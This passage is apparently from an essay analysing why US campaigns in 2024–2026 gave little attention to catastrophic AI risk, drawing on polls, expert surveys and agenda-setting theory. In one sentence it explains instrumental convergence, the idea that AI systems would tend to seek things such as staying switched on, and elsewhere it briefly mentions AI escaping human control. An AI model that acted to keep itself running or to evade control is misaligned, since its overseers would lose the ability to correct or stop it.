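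Quinnipiac and ABC published their results within weeks of each other, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain much of the 40-point difference. ABC asked how big the risk is, while Quinnipiac asked how people feel about something that AI "could potentially" do, and a person can be concerned about an unlikely event if it would be terrible enough. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell ABC that the risk is not high, without contradicting herself.

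YouGov's question is similarly ambiguous. Respondents asked how concerned they are about a "possibility" may report how upset they would be if it happened, or report less concern because they think it won't. Within two weeks of the April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, surveyed 2,444 adults and asked separately about worry and about the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years. The answers about probability therefore don't depend on how respondents interpret "concerned".

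Sponsors influence poll results mainly by choosing how to word the question. In August 2023, the radio station WIOD reported a YouGov poll in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation, had commissioned it. In YouGov's own surveys that year, 43% to 46% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov conducted both sets of interviews, so its recruitment methods can't explain the gap. The sponsored poll covered registered voters instead of all adults, but its wording matters more, because even people who aren't very worried can agree that something "could someday" be a threat.

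The sponsored result is not false, but it comes from a question that is easier to agree with. A headline saying that three-quarters of voters see AI as a threat to humanity leaves out the question's words "could someday". An industry group could just as honestly get a reassuring result by asking whether AI is likely to cause human extinction in the next ten years.

Some answers may also reflect opinions people have hardly thought through. A Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025 led to headlines that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). Both could be true, for instance if a less intelligent AI mishandled weapons, but probably few respondents had reasoned that way. People who haven't settled on a view are the most likely to be swayed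 by a question's wording, and a change of a few points in the share of them who fear extinction is weak evidence that any of them have changed their minds.

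## Why political attention lagged behind expert concern

AI researchers have estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in surveys since 2016. That year, Hillary Clinton's staff dreaded hearing her talk about robots at a town hall. In 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centers, while the loss of human control over AI came up in only a few speeches. Political attention lagged partly because experts disagreed with one another and were in several ways more optimistic about AI than voters were.

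### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, inviting people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It conducted the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median researcher saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean estimate was 18.3%. The median had been 5% in 2023.

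The researchers' estimates varied widely around these averages. A quarter put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, as the political writer Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He overstates the disagreement when he concludes that the field can't agree on anything, since 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But the researchers split almost evenly over how fast AI should develop worldwide in the next five years, with 34% most optimistic about faster progress, 34% about slower progress, and 29% about the current pace. Politicians could therefore have found hundreds of experts to support either slowing AI down or speeding it up.

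Only about 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell guessed that junior researchers and people eager to share their views were more likely to answer such surveys. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents were randomly given different versions of the question, and that the median for each of the three was 5% or 10% in 2023. These results answer doubts about the wording but not about who replied. The sample may also leave out some of the most worried researchers, because the leading AI companies now publish less and their staff are probably underrepresented.

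Few AI researchers name catastrophe when an open-ended question asks what worries them most. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyzed a summer 2024 survey that asked 4,260 researchers what one thing about AI most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the effect on jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and instructions. Some of that 4% were probably thinking of catastrophe too, but the total would still be small.

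The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can see a 10% chance of AI ending humanity and still name misinformation first, just as a voter can call AI very important to her vote and still tell Gallup that inflation is the country's biggest problem. Comparing experts' answers to a direct question about extinction with the subjects politicians raise on their own exaggerates the lag, because few experts raised extinction on their own either.

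Other surveys ask about smaller disasters or set a deadline. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could read each other's anonymous reasoning. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so a single cyberattack that caused that much damage would qualify. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers both a much worse disaster and a much smaller one.

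| Outcome | Experts' estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, with no deadline | 10% (median) | Portfolio |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% if slow, 1% if rapid (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
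| AI with dangerous capabilities causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | Saeri and colleagues |
| One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |

A politician could quote either 0.08% or 62% from the same panel of experts, and both figures would be accurate.

### Experts compared with the public

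AI experts worry less than the public on many questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts found through 21 conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 51% of the public were. The experts were also much less worried about job losses. One exception was Andrew Yang's best-known forecast, the loss of truck-driving jobs, which 62% of the experts but only 33% of the public expected.

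Experts think severe AI accidents are more likely than the public does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median estimate of the chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage was 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Researchers can expect large benefits from AI and also see a serious chance of disaster. A member of Congress who talked to AI researchers in 2024 would mostly have met optimists, and might not have heard about the risk of disaster without asking.

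About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. Most of both groups would therefore have agreed with a candidate who promised stricter rules in 2024.

### The appeals of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had 24.1 million views, and his warning soon dominated headlines and cable news, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

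Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his personal estimate and that he considered the risk from current models low. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

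The nonprofit Palisade Research then published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

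Nanda's figure is the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey, which had attracted little political attention. Unlike earlier warnings, those in 2026 came from named employees who had seen the newest systems, and some of them gave much shorter deadlines. Coxon also made a demand, which the 2023 extinction statement had not done. He wanted companies to coordinate and perhaps to temporarily stop making their models more capable if safety work could not keep up.

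Political attention to AI risk lagged behind expert concern for longer in campaigns than in government. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described policymakers in Washington and Sacramento rushing to impose new safeguards, and Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence the same month. Most campaign advertising, however, remained focused on electricity.

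### How problems reach politicians

Economist Anthony Downs described a pattern in public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only some experts and interest groups are alarmed about a problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which is confident that society can solve it. Gradually people realize what a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. They lose interest, and after that the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, though the agencies that governments set up while interest was high often survive.

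AI's history up to 2025 fits Downs's issue-attention cycle quite well. Alarm spread in the spring of 2023, and by late 2024 fewer Americans told YouGov they feared extinction. Britain and the United States kept their AI safety institutes, under new names. But Downs gives no timetable, and his cycle does not explain why one AI issue would reach campaigns before another.

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the American federal government about health and transport. He concluded that a subject moves up the agenda when three things come together: a problem that people think someone should fix, a workable proposal, and a favorable political mood. Each can exist for years without the others. Officials learn of problems through regular statistics, disasters and complaints about existing programs.

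### Competition from prices and war

Voters have limited attention, so a sudden rise in gas prices leaves less for AI. In January 2026 half of Americans said gas prices had gone down, but by April, after the war with Iran had begun, 93% said they had gone up, according to Marquette Law School (2026). In July Pew Research Center (2026) found that the economy was by far the topic voters most wanted candidates to talk about.

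The conflict with Iran seems to have competed with AI for attention mainly by raising prices. In May, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts to choose one issue for Congress to make a top priority (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). Only 2% chose the conflict, and 1% chose AI.

Prices and war explain why AI was not the top issue in 2026, but campaigns had also neglected it in calmer years. Inflation and unemployment were both low in 2019, yet Yang was the only presidential candidate to build a campaign around automation. Campaigns also address minor issues. Gallup's 2024 list of 22 issues included several that few voters ranked first. In 2026, opposition to data centers grew despite the surge in gas prices, and Marquette Law School's April survey found it growing among all partisan groups.

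### Harms that few people have felt

When a danger has not yet hurt anyone, a candidate has no victims to defend. Experts also place most of the danger well after the next election, and House members face voters every two years. The median expert estimate of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 is 1%, even if progress is rapid.

Disasters can make a danger concrete. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare event that does harm, or suggests greater harm to come, to a particular place or group, and that policymakers and the public learn of at about the same time. These events had more effect when organized groups were ready to use them, as environmentalists were after oil spills.

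The July break-in at Hugging Face was sudden and rare, and it suggested worse to come. But it killed nobody, its victim was a company few voters knew, and the details emerged over several weeks. Even so, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article said those weeks might be remembered as when fears of an AI catastrophe entered public awareness. For most of the previous two years, it said, people had paid more attention to AI's economic promise and economic risks.

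The campaign against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s suggests that a threat's distance does not fully explain why voters give it little attention. In 1982 voters in several American states approved measures calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals, to prevent a war that had never happened. Those voters had seen pictures of Hiroshima, however, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. Many Americans can imagine an AI catastrophe even without such a precedent. In June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but most of them ranked other issues higher.

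### No trusted party

In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections*, Petrocik (1996) argues that candidates prefer to talk about issues on which voters already trust their party. In his account, a party usually earns that trust over decades, but it can also gain a temporary advantage when something goes wrong while its opponents are in power.

Neither party had such an advantage on AI in July 2026, when Daniller and colleagues found that about half of adults agreed with neither. Voters also did not divide neatly along party lines over what to do. In a September poll for Politico, reported by Blaze News, 58% of people on the left and 44% on the right, grouped by their 2024 vote, wanted to pause AI development. Even on the right, slightly more people supported a pause than wanted development to continue unabated. A Republican would therefore have annoyed many of her own voters by either supporting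 or opposing a pause.

It is hard to tell whether the lack of a party that voters trusted on AI caused the parties' silence or resulted from it, because a party cannot earn trust on a subject it never discusses. An ambitious candidate might also see an opportunity in an issue that no party has claimed. South Korea's main candidates, for example, competed to be the one voters associated with AI.

### Disagreement among experts

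When experts disagree in public, politicians who don't want to act can cite the ones who support them. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, published soon after Coxon's resignation, gives an example of the disagreement voters were hearing. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered human extinction the most likely outcome. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a much smarter AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that designing such a virus would probably fail, since otherwise "drug design would be very easy". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that nobody could prove or disprove the prediction.

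Experts disagree partly because they know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. This does not prove that they would worry more if they learned more, because people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it.

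The example of climate change suggests that expert agreement would not have been enough to draw political attention to AI risk. Scientists agree far more about the causes of climate change than AI researchers do about the risk of extinction from AI, yet voters ranked climate change second from last on Gallup's list of election issues in 2024.

### Money and lobbying

AI industry donors can discourage candidates from supporting regulation by attacking a few who do. The super PAC Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and other legislators could see the danger of sponsoring a similar bill. Companies also lobby officeholders directly, as they did before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the act.

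But the group did not exist until August 2025, so it cannot have kept AI out of the 2024 election. Ordinary lobbying was under way by then, but it influences the text of bills more than what candidates say at rallies. Public First wanted stricter rules and had plenty of money, yet its super PACs' ads mostly left AI out too, which is even harder to reconcile with this explanation. If fear of the industry had been the main reason for silence, the industry's opponents should have been eager to talk about AI. They seem to have concluded that other subjects would win more votes.

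### Journalists and debate moderators

In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues of the presidential campaign were. The voters' ranking closely matched the amount of coverage each issue received in the news they were likely to see. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) argued that the news affects which subjects people think about, even if it does not change their opinions. The match alone can't show that coverage influenced voters' priorities, but later experiments supported the idea.

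Journalists did little to raise the profile of AI in the 2024 American campaign. Moderators asked nothing about it in the three televised general election debates, so neither Trump nor Harris had to explain what should replace the executive order on AI that Trump had promised to repeal.

Debate moderators also ask about the issues candidates campaign on. They asked about automation in October 2019, when one candidate on stage had been campaigning on it for nearly two years. In South Korea's first debate of 2025, Lee Jun-seok challenged his rival over a free national chatbot because that rival had made it a leading promise. Neither major American candidate gave moderators a similar reason to ask about AI in 2024.

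### What congressional staff expected

Politicians may have ignored AI because they misjudged voters. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional staff systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions on other issues. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were further off.

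In the April 2026 survey by Punchbowl News and the public affairs firm LSG, only 6% of senior staff put AI and data centers among voters' top three issues. The survey was probably small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents, including chiefs of staff, legislative directors and press secretaries, and 6% of a group that size is about five people.

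The 94% of surveyed staff who left AI out of voters' top three issues were right. In Navigator Research's May survey, only 1% of likely voters in competitive districts wanted Congress to make AI its top priority. The staff survey is therefore evidence against the idea that politicians underestimated how highly voters ranked AI.

They could still have underestimated how angry people were about data centers, which Punchbowl News did not ask about separately. Somewhat more staff chose energy than AI in the survey, but only 8% of Democratic staff did, compared with 19% of Republican staff, even though Democrats had won elections on power bills five months earlier. Democratic staff may have counted those bills under the cost of living, which almost all of them chose. Governor Josh Shapiro declared Pennsylvania "all in on AI" but later ran ads about data centers, which suggests that he changed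 his estimate of what voters wanted.

### Why power bills came first

The 2025 and 2026 campaigns are a rough test of these explanations, because candidates talked about electricity bills long before many of them mentioned catastrophic risks from AI.

| Suggested reason for the lag | What one would expect if it were the main reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and war crowd AI out | AI reaches campaigns where it affects prices | Power bills became the leading AI issue |
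| The worst harms seem distant | Harms that people can already see come first | Power bills came before catastrophe and job losses |
| Neither party has an advantage | Both parties avoid AI until voters trust one of them | Both attacked data centers, Democrats far more |
| Experts disagree | Candidates wait until experts agree | Candidates blamed data centers despite conflicting evidence |
| Donors and lobbyists discourage candidates | Candidates avoid offending the AI industry | Hundreds of campaigns criticized data centers |
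| Journalists do not ask | More coverage leads candidates to discuss catastrophe | Heavy coverage in September led to a few speeches |
| Politicians misjudge voters | Staff rank AI lower than voters do | Staff correctly left it out of the top three |

Expert disagreement is a weak explanation for the lag, because candidates don't need experts to agree before they use an issue. Candidates blamed data centers for higher electricity bills, even in Alaska, although researchers had found little evidence that data centers raised bills in most of the country. Disagreement may still hold back discussion of catastrophe, however, because voters can see for themselves that a bill has gone up but depend on experts to tell them whether an AI system might escape human control.

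Donor influence also does little to explain what candidates say. Companies that wanted light regulation also wanted data centers, but candidates still attacked data centers. Money may still have weakened bills such as the RAISE Act, which few voters were following.

Petrocik's theory of issue ownership helps explain the lag. In his account, a party can gain a temporary advantage on an issue, which he calls a "lease", when the other party can be blamed for current problems. Democrats had no lasting reputation on AI, but they could blame Republicans for rising electricity prices because Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. Nobody could blame the president in the same way for an AI catastrophe that had not happened. Trump's "hoax" remarks came closest to giving Democrats a record to attack, and Jon Ossoff used them.

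Candidates took up power bills before other AI issues. Voters' preoccupation with prices and the remoteness of AI's worst harms could each explain that order, so it cannot show which mattered more. Job losses are a better test because they also affect household finances, and most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. If a connection to household finances had been enough, candidates would have talked about jobs as often as bills, but they talked about jobs less. Most people knew nobody who had lost work to AI, although they had already received higher electricity bills.

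Power bills also met every condition on Kingdon's list. Voters saw what they owed every month, and candidates could explain their remedy in a short ad by saying that data centers should pay their fair share. The 2025 elections were already about the cost of living. Residents could take their complaints to zoning hearings and utility commissions, and local groups were organizing them, much as environmentalists had done after the oil spills Birkland studied. Someone frightened by Coxon's posts had no local hearing to attend. Politicians who agreed with him were choosing between inspections, a treaty and a ban, and voters had no obvious test for judging any of these.

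Timing explains only part of the difference. The warnings of September 2026 came just eight weeks before the election, while campaigns had had almost a year to study how Democrats won on power bills in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia. But the warnings of 2023 came well over a year before the 2024 election, and candidates said even less about catastrophe then.

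## Whether the attention is adequate

AI took up 11 of the 17,400 words in the September 2024 presidential debate. In 2026, ads about data centers made up perhaps 1.5% to 3% of political ad spending, and catastrophic AI risk came up in a few speeches. Whether this was enough depends on the test. Attention could be judged by whether it matched the size of the danger or voters' priorities. A more practical test is whether voters learned enough to tell the parties' policies apart. The most demanding test is whether the campaign gave the winners a mandate, meaning recognizable permission from voters to pass particular laws. The 2026 campaign did well only at matching voters' priorities.

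### The size of the danger

Expected deaths are a crude way to compare dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% if AI progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, the rapid case would mean at least 340,000 expected American deaths (340 million people × 0.1 × 0.01) and the slow case about 27,000. Road crashes kill around 40,000 Americans a year, or 160,000 over four years, so AI's expected toll by 2030 is about twice that of road crashes in the rapid case and about a sixth of it in the slow case.

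Candidates for Congress hardly mention road deaths, so campaigns don't divide their attention in proportion to expected deaths. The danger from AI also matters less to an election if the winners can't reduce it. If a new Congress could cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, that would save an expected 34,000 American lives, but nobody knows whether it could.

Still, the 2026 campaign seems to fall short of any version of this standard. The median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10%, with no deadline. Even a skeptic who divided that by a hundred would be left with a one-in-a-thousand chance, which surely deserves more than a few speeches. Most of the advertising was instead about data centers, often their effect on power bills.

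### Voters' own priorities

In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centers the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute. Voters polled by Gallup ranked the subject tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. Given those results, 1.5% to 3% of ad spending seems like at least as much attention as voters wanted.

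Advocates of AI regulation prefer to cite other polls. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says 81% of voters in his group's polling wanted candidates who support AI safety. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* cites a survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. Neither figure measures how much weight voters give the issue. The 81% figure is also unsurprising, since few voters would say they want a candidate who opposes safety.

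This standard is flawed because voters learn what is important partly from campaigns and the news. The standard would have excused the near silence about AI in 2024, and it would excuse silence about any new danger until most people had noticed it. Yet one reason to elect representatives is that they have time to look further ahead than voters do.

### Telling the parties apart

By the autumn of 2026, voters who simply wanted more AI regulation, or less, had a reasonable idea of how to vote. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described President Trump as "all gas, no brakes", while prominent Democrats were calling for binding federal rules.

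The details of candidates' AI policies were much harder to make out. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, power bills and children's safety, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats' proposals ranged from safety standards written by a federal agency to a charter like a bank's, National Law Review reported, and Democrats disagreed about licensing, taxes and developers' liability. A voter who wanted companies to get permission before releasing a powerful model had to vote for the same party as one who only wanted companies to publish their test results. The two candidates who had spelled out plans for outside testing, Alex Bores and Mallory McMorrow, had both lost their primaries.

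### A mandate for particular laws

In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that an election shows which candidate voters preferred but can't show which of the winner's policies they supported. Politicians often believe in mandates anyway. *Mandate Politics* (Grossback, Peterson and Stimson, 2006) found that after the surprising American elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, members of Congress temporarily departed from their usual voting patterns, as if voters had sent them a message.

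The 2026 result could become that kind of mandate, because it was bigger than almost anyone had predicted. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cited the exit poll and wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. But the poll's question about AI and data centers named no law, so the answers don't show which laws voters want Congress to pass.

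The local ballot measures come much closer to a mandate in Dahl's strict sense, since people voted on the text itself. A few winning candidates also made a definite promise central to their campaigns. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, promised a moratorium on new data centers. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, centered his campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Very few members of the new Congress can say that their voters chose a specific plan for laws on the most powerful AI models.

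### The case for more campaign attention

Officials can neglect an issue if they lose no votes by doing so. In mid-September, when warnings about AI were all over the news, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Congress still hadn't passed a general AI law by the election. In Britain, the Labour government put off the binding rules for AI developers that it had promised in 2024. It probably risked little by doing so, since few people had voted for it because of AI.

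Organized interests stay active when voters lose interest. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied fights over the rules for corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public wasn't paying attention. They knew the subject better than politicians did, could afford lobbyists, and often sat on the committees that drafted the rules. Those advantages shrank when voters began to care, because politicians then had something to lose by siding with business.

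Colorado's AI law fits this argument well. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies on notices to the people affected. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. Neither the replacement nor the proposed statement became a national campaign issue.

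Other state laws count against Culpepper, because they passed with little electoral attention and over the industry's objections. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, about one in nine of the bills introduced. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, and he signed it anyway, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. The Senate's 99–1 vote against barring states from regulating AI came 16 months before the next national election. (The trade group wants a single federal rule, so it has a reason to make the number of state laws look large, and some of the 131 were surely minor.)

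These laws show that legislatures can act on an issue that gets little attention in a national campaign. They are weaker evidence that business loses when few people are watching. When Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to New York's RAISE Act, the AI policy newsletter Transformer ran a headline saying that she "guts" it. California's law on catastrophic AI risk requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a major new model. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* argued that xAI's Grok 4.5 was exactly the kind of model the law was meant for, and questioned whether the law had any real force. Attorneys general, musicians and child safety groups were also watching these bills closely, even if most voters weren't.

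Super PACs give supporters of regulation another reason to want voters to pay attention to AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused the super PAC Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Such a threat works best when legislators think voters won't notice what they do on the issue. After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending.

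The danger from AI companies' election spending is easy to exaggerate, though. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the companies were getting very little in return for the millions of dollars they had spent across 35 elections.

### The case against

A campaign can turn a worry shared by both parties' voters into a partisan fight. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, thought that a federal AI bill known as GAAIA might be a deal worth making, but reported that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms. Republican leaders in the House were reportedly skeptical too, so the election wasn't the only obstacle, but it gave Democrats a reason to oppose a bill they might have supported in another year.

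Campaigns also reward symbolic gestures. On 29 October, five days before the vote, House progressives introduced a resolution declaring that the government should not bail out AI companies if the AI boom collapses. HR NEWS pointed out in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that no bailout was under consideration. September's White House accord addressed the right subject, the control of powerful models, but it was also a gesture because it let the companies police themselves.

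The more serious objection is that attention may go to measures that do little about the worst risks. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer warned that AI companies can move data centers to other states or countries, or "even into space". Cato noted that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A town that bans a data center protects its water and limits noise, but the ban does not require any testing of the model that the company then trains elsewhere.

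That objection isn't decisive, because training more powerful models takes enormous computing power. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity. A delay on that scale might slow AI development, at least in the United States, and give safety researchers more time. But it would hold back hospitals' cloud storage along with new AI models, and companies could respond by using less computing power for safety tests. A law about testing would probably be more useful to someone mainly worried about loss of control.

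Newton also recalled the anger at social media companies after the 2016 election. Politicians talked about it for years, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation, so regulating the companies fell mainly to judges and juries.

### Climate change

Presidential candidates have neglected large dangers before. Grist, an environmental news site, timed the three presidential debates of 2016 and found that climate change and other environmental issues took up about 2% of them.

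| Subject | Time in general election presidential debates |
|---|---|
| Nuclear arms, 1984 | Repeated questions in a 90-minute debate on foreign policy and defense |
| Climate change, 2012 | None in three debates |
| Climate and environment, 2016 | 5 minutes 27 seconds in three debates |
| AI, 2024 | A few seconds in two debates |

Climate change got more attention in 2020, when moderators asked about it in both presidential debates. Two years later Congress passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans ended many of its tax credits early through Trump's tax and spending law. Greater attention preceded a major law, but keeping that law intact depended on its supporters holding their majority.

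Gallup found in 1997 that about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008) showed that by 2008 the shares were about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) traced some of the Republican skepticism to news coverage that featured many Democratic politicians, which led Republican voters to see the issue as a Democratic cause. On AI, a gap between the parties seems to have opened within about a year.

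That history only partly supports those who would rather keep AI out of campaigns. In 2008 both presidential nominees, Barack Obama and John McCain, proposed limiting carbon emissions and letting companies trade permits, but climate change still became a more partisan issue. Nobody mentioned it in the 2012 debates, and the divide persisted. It seems to matter more whether prominent people in both parties keep asking for action, as Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley still do on AI.

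The comparison with climate change has limits. Warming is gradual and measurable, so if a bill fails in one Congress, there is time to try again in the next. AI companies, however, released several generations of models within a single congressional term. The industries' politics also differ, since fossil fuel companies mostly opposed climate laws, while the AI industry has funded both sides of the debate over AI laws.

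### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign is the best modern example of a movement that got a catastrophic danger onto the ballot. In 1980 the defense researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

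The nuclear freeze movement didn't win a freeze. In May 1983 the House passed a weakened, nonbinding resolution, and three weeks later it voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. This let some members claim to have opposed the arms race while also funding it. The Senate rejected the freeze, and Walter Mondale, who supported it, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan in 1984.

The movement may still have achieved a good deal. Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in 1982, began to say that nobody could win a nuclear war, and signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987 that abolished a class of missiles. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, gives protesters much of the credit. Others emphasize Gorbachev's reforms and Reagan's own horror of nuclear war. The movement probably made arms control politically necessary but did not decide what form arms control took.

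Attention to nuclear arms has also made things worse. In 1960 the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union, but John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor, and as president he went on building missiles. A campaign about AI could also make things worse if candidates mostly promise to beat China.

The freeze is an encouraging precedent for AI, but a limited one. Two governments owned nearly all the weapons, and each could count many of the other's missiles from satellites. AI models are built by private companies, in data centers that look the same whether they are used to train a dangerous system or stream films. Supporters of a pause also have nothing as obvious as a missile to freeze. Local data center measures resemble the freeze votes in popularity and how quickly they spread, but most of their supporters wanted to protect a particular place, whereas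 freeze supporters wanted to prevent a war.

### How people read the result

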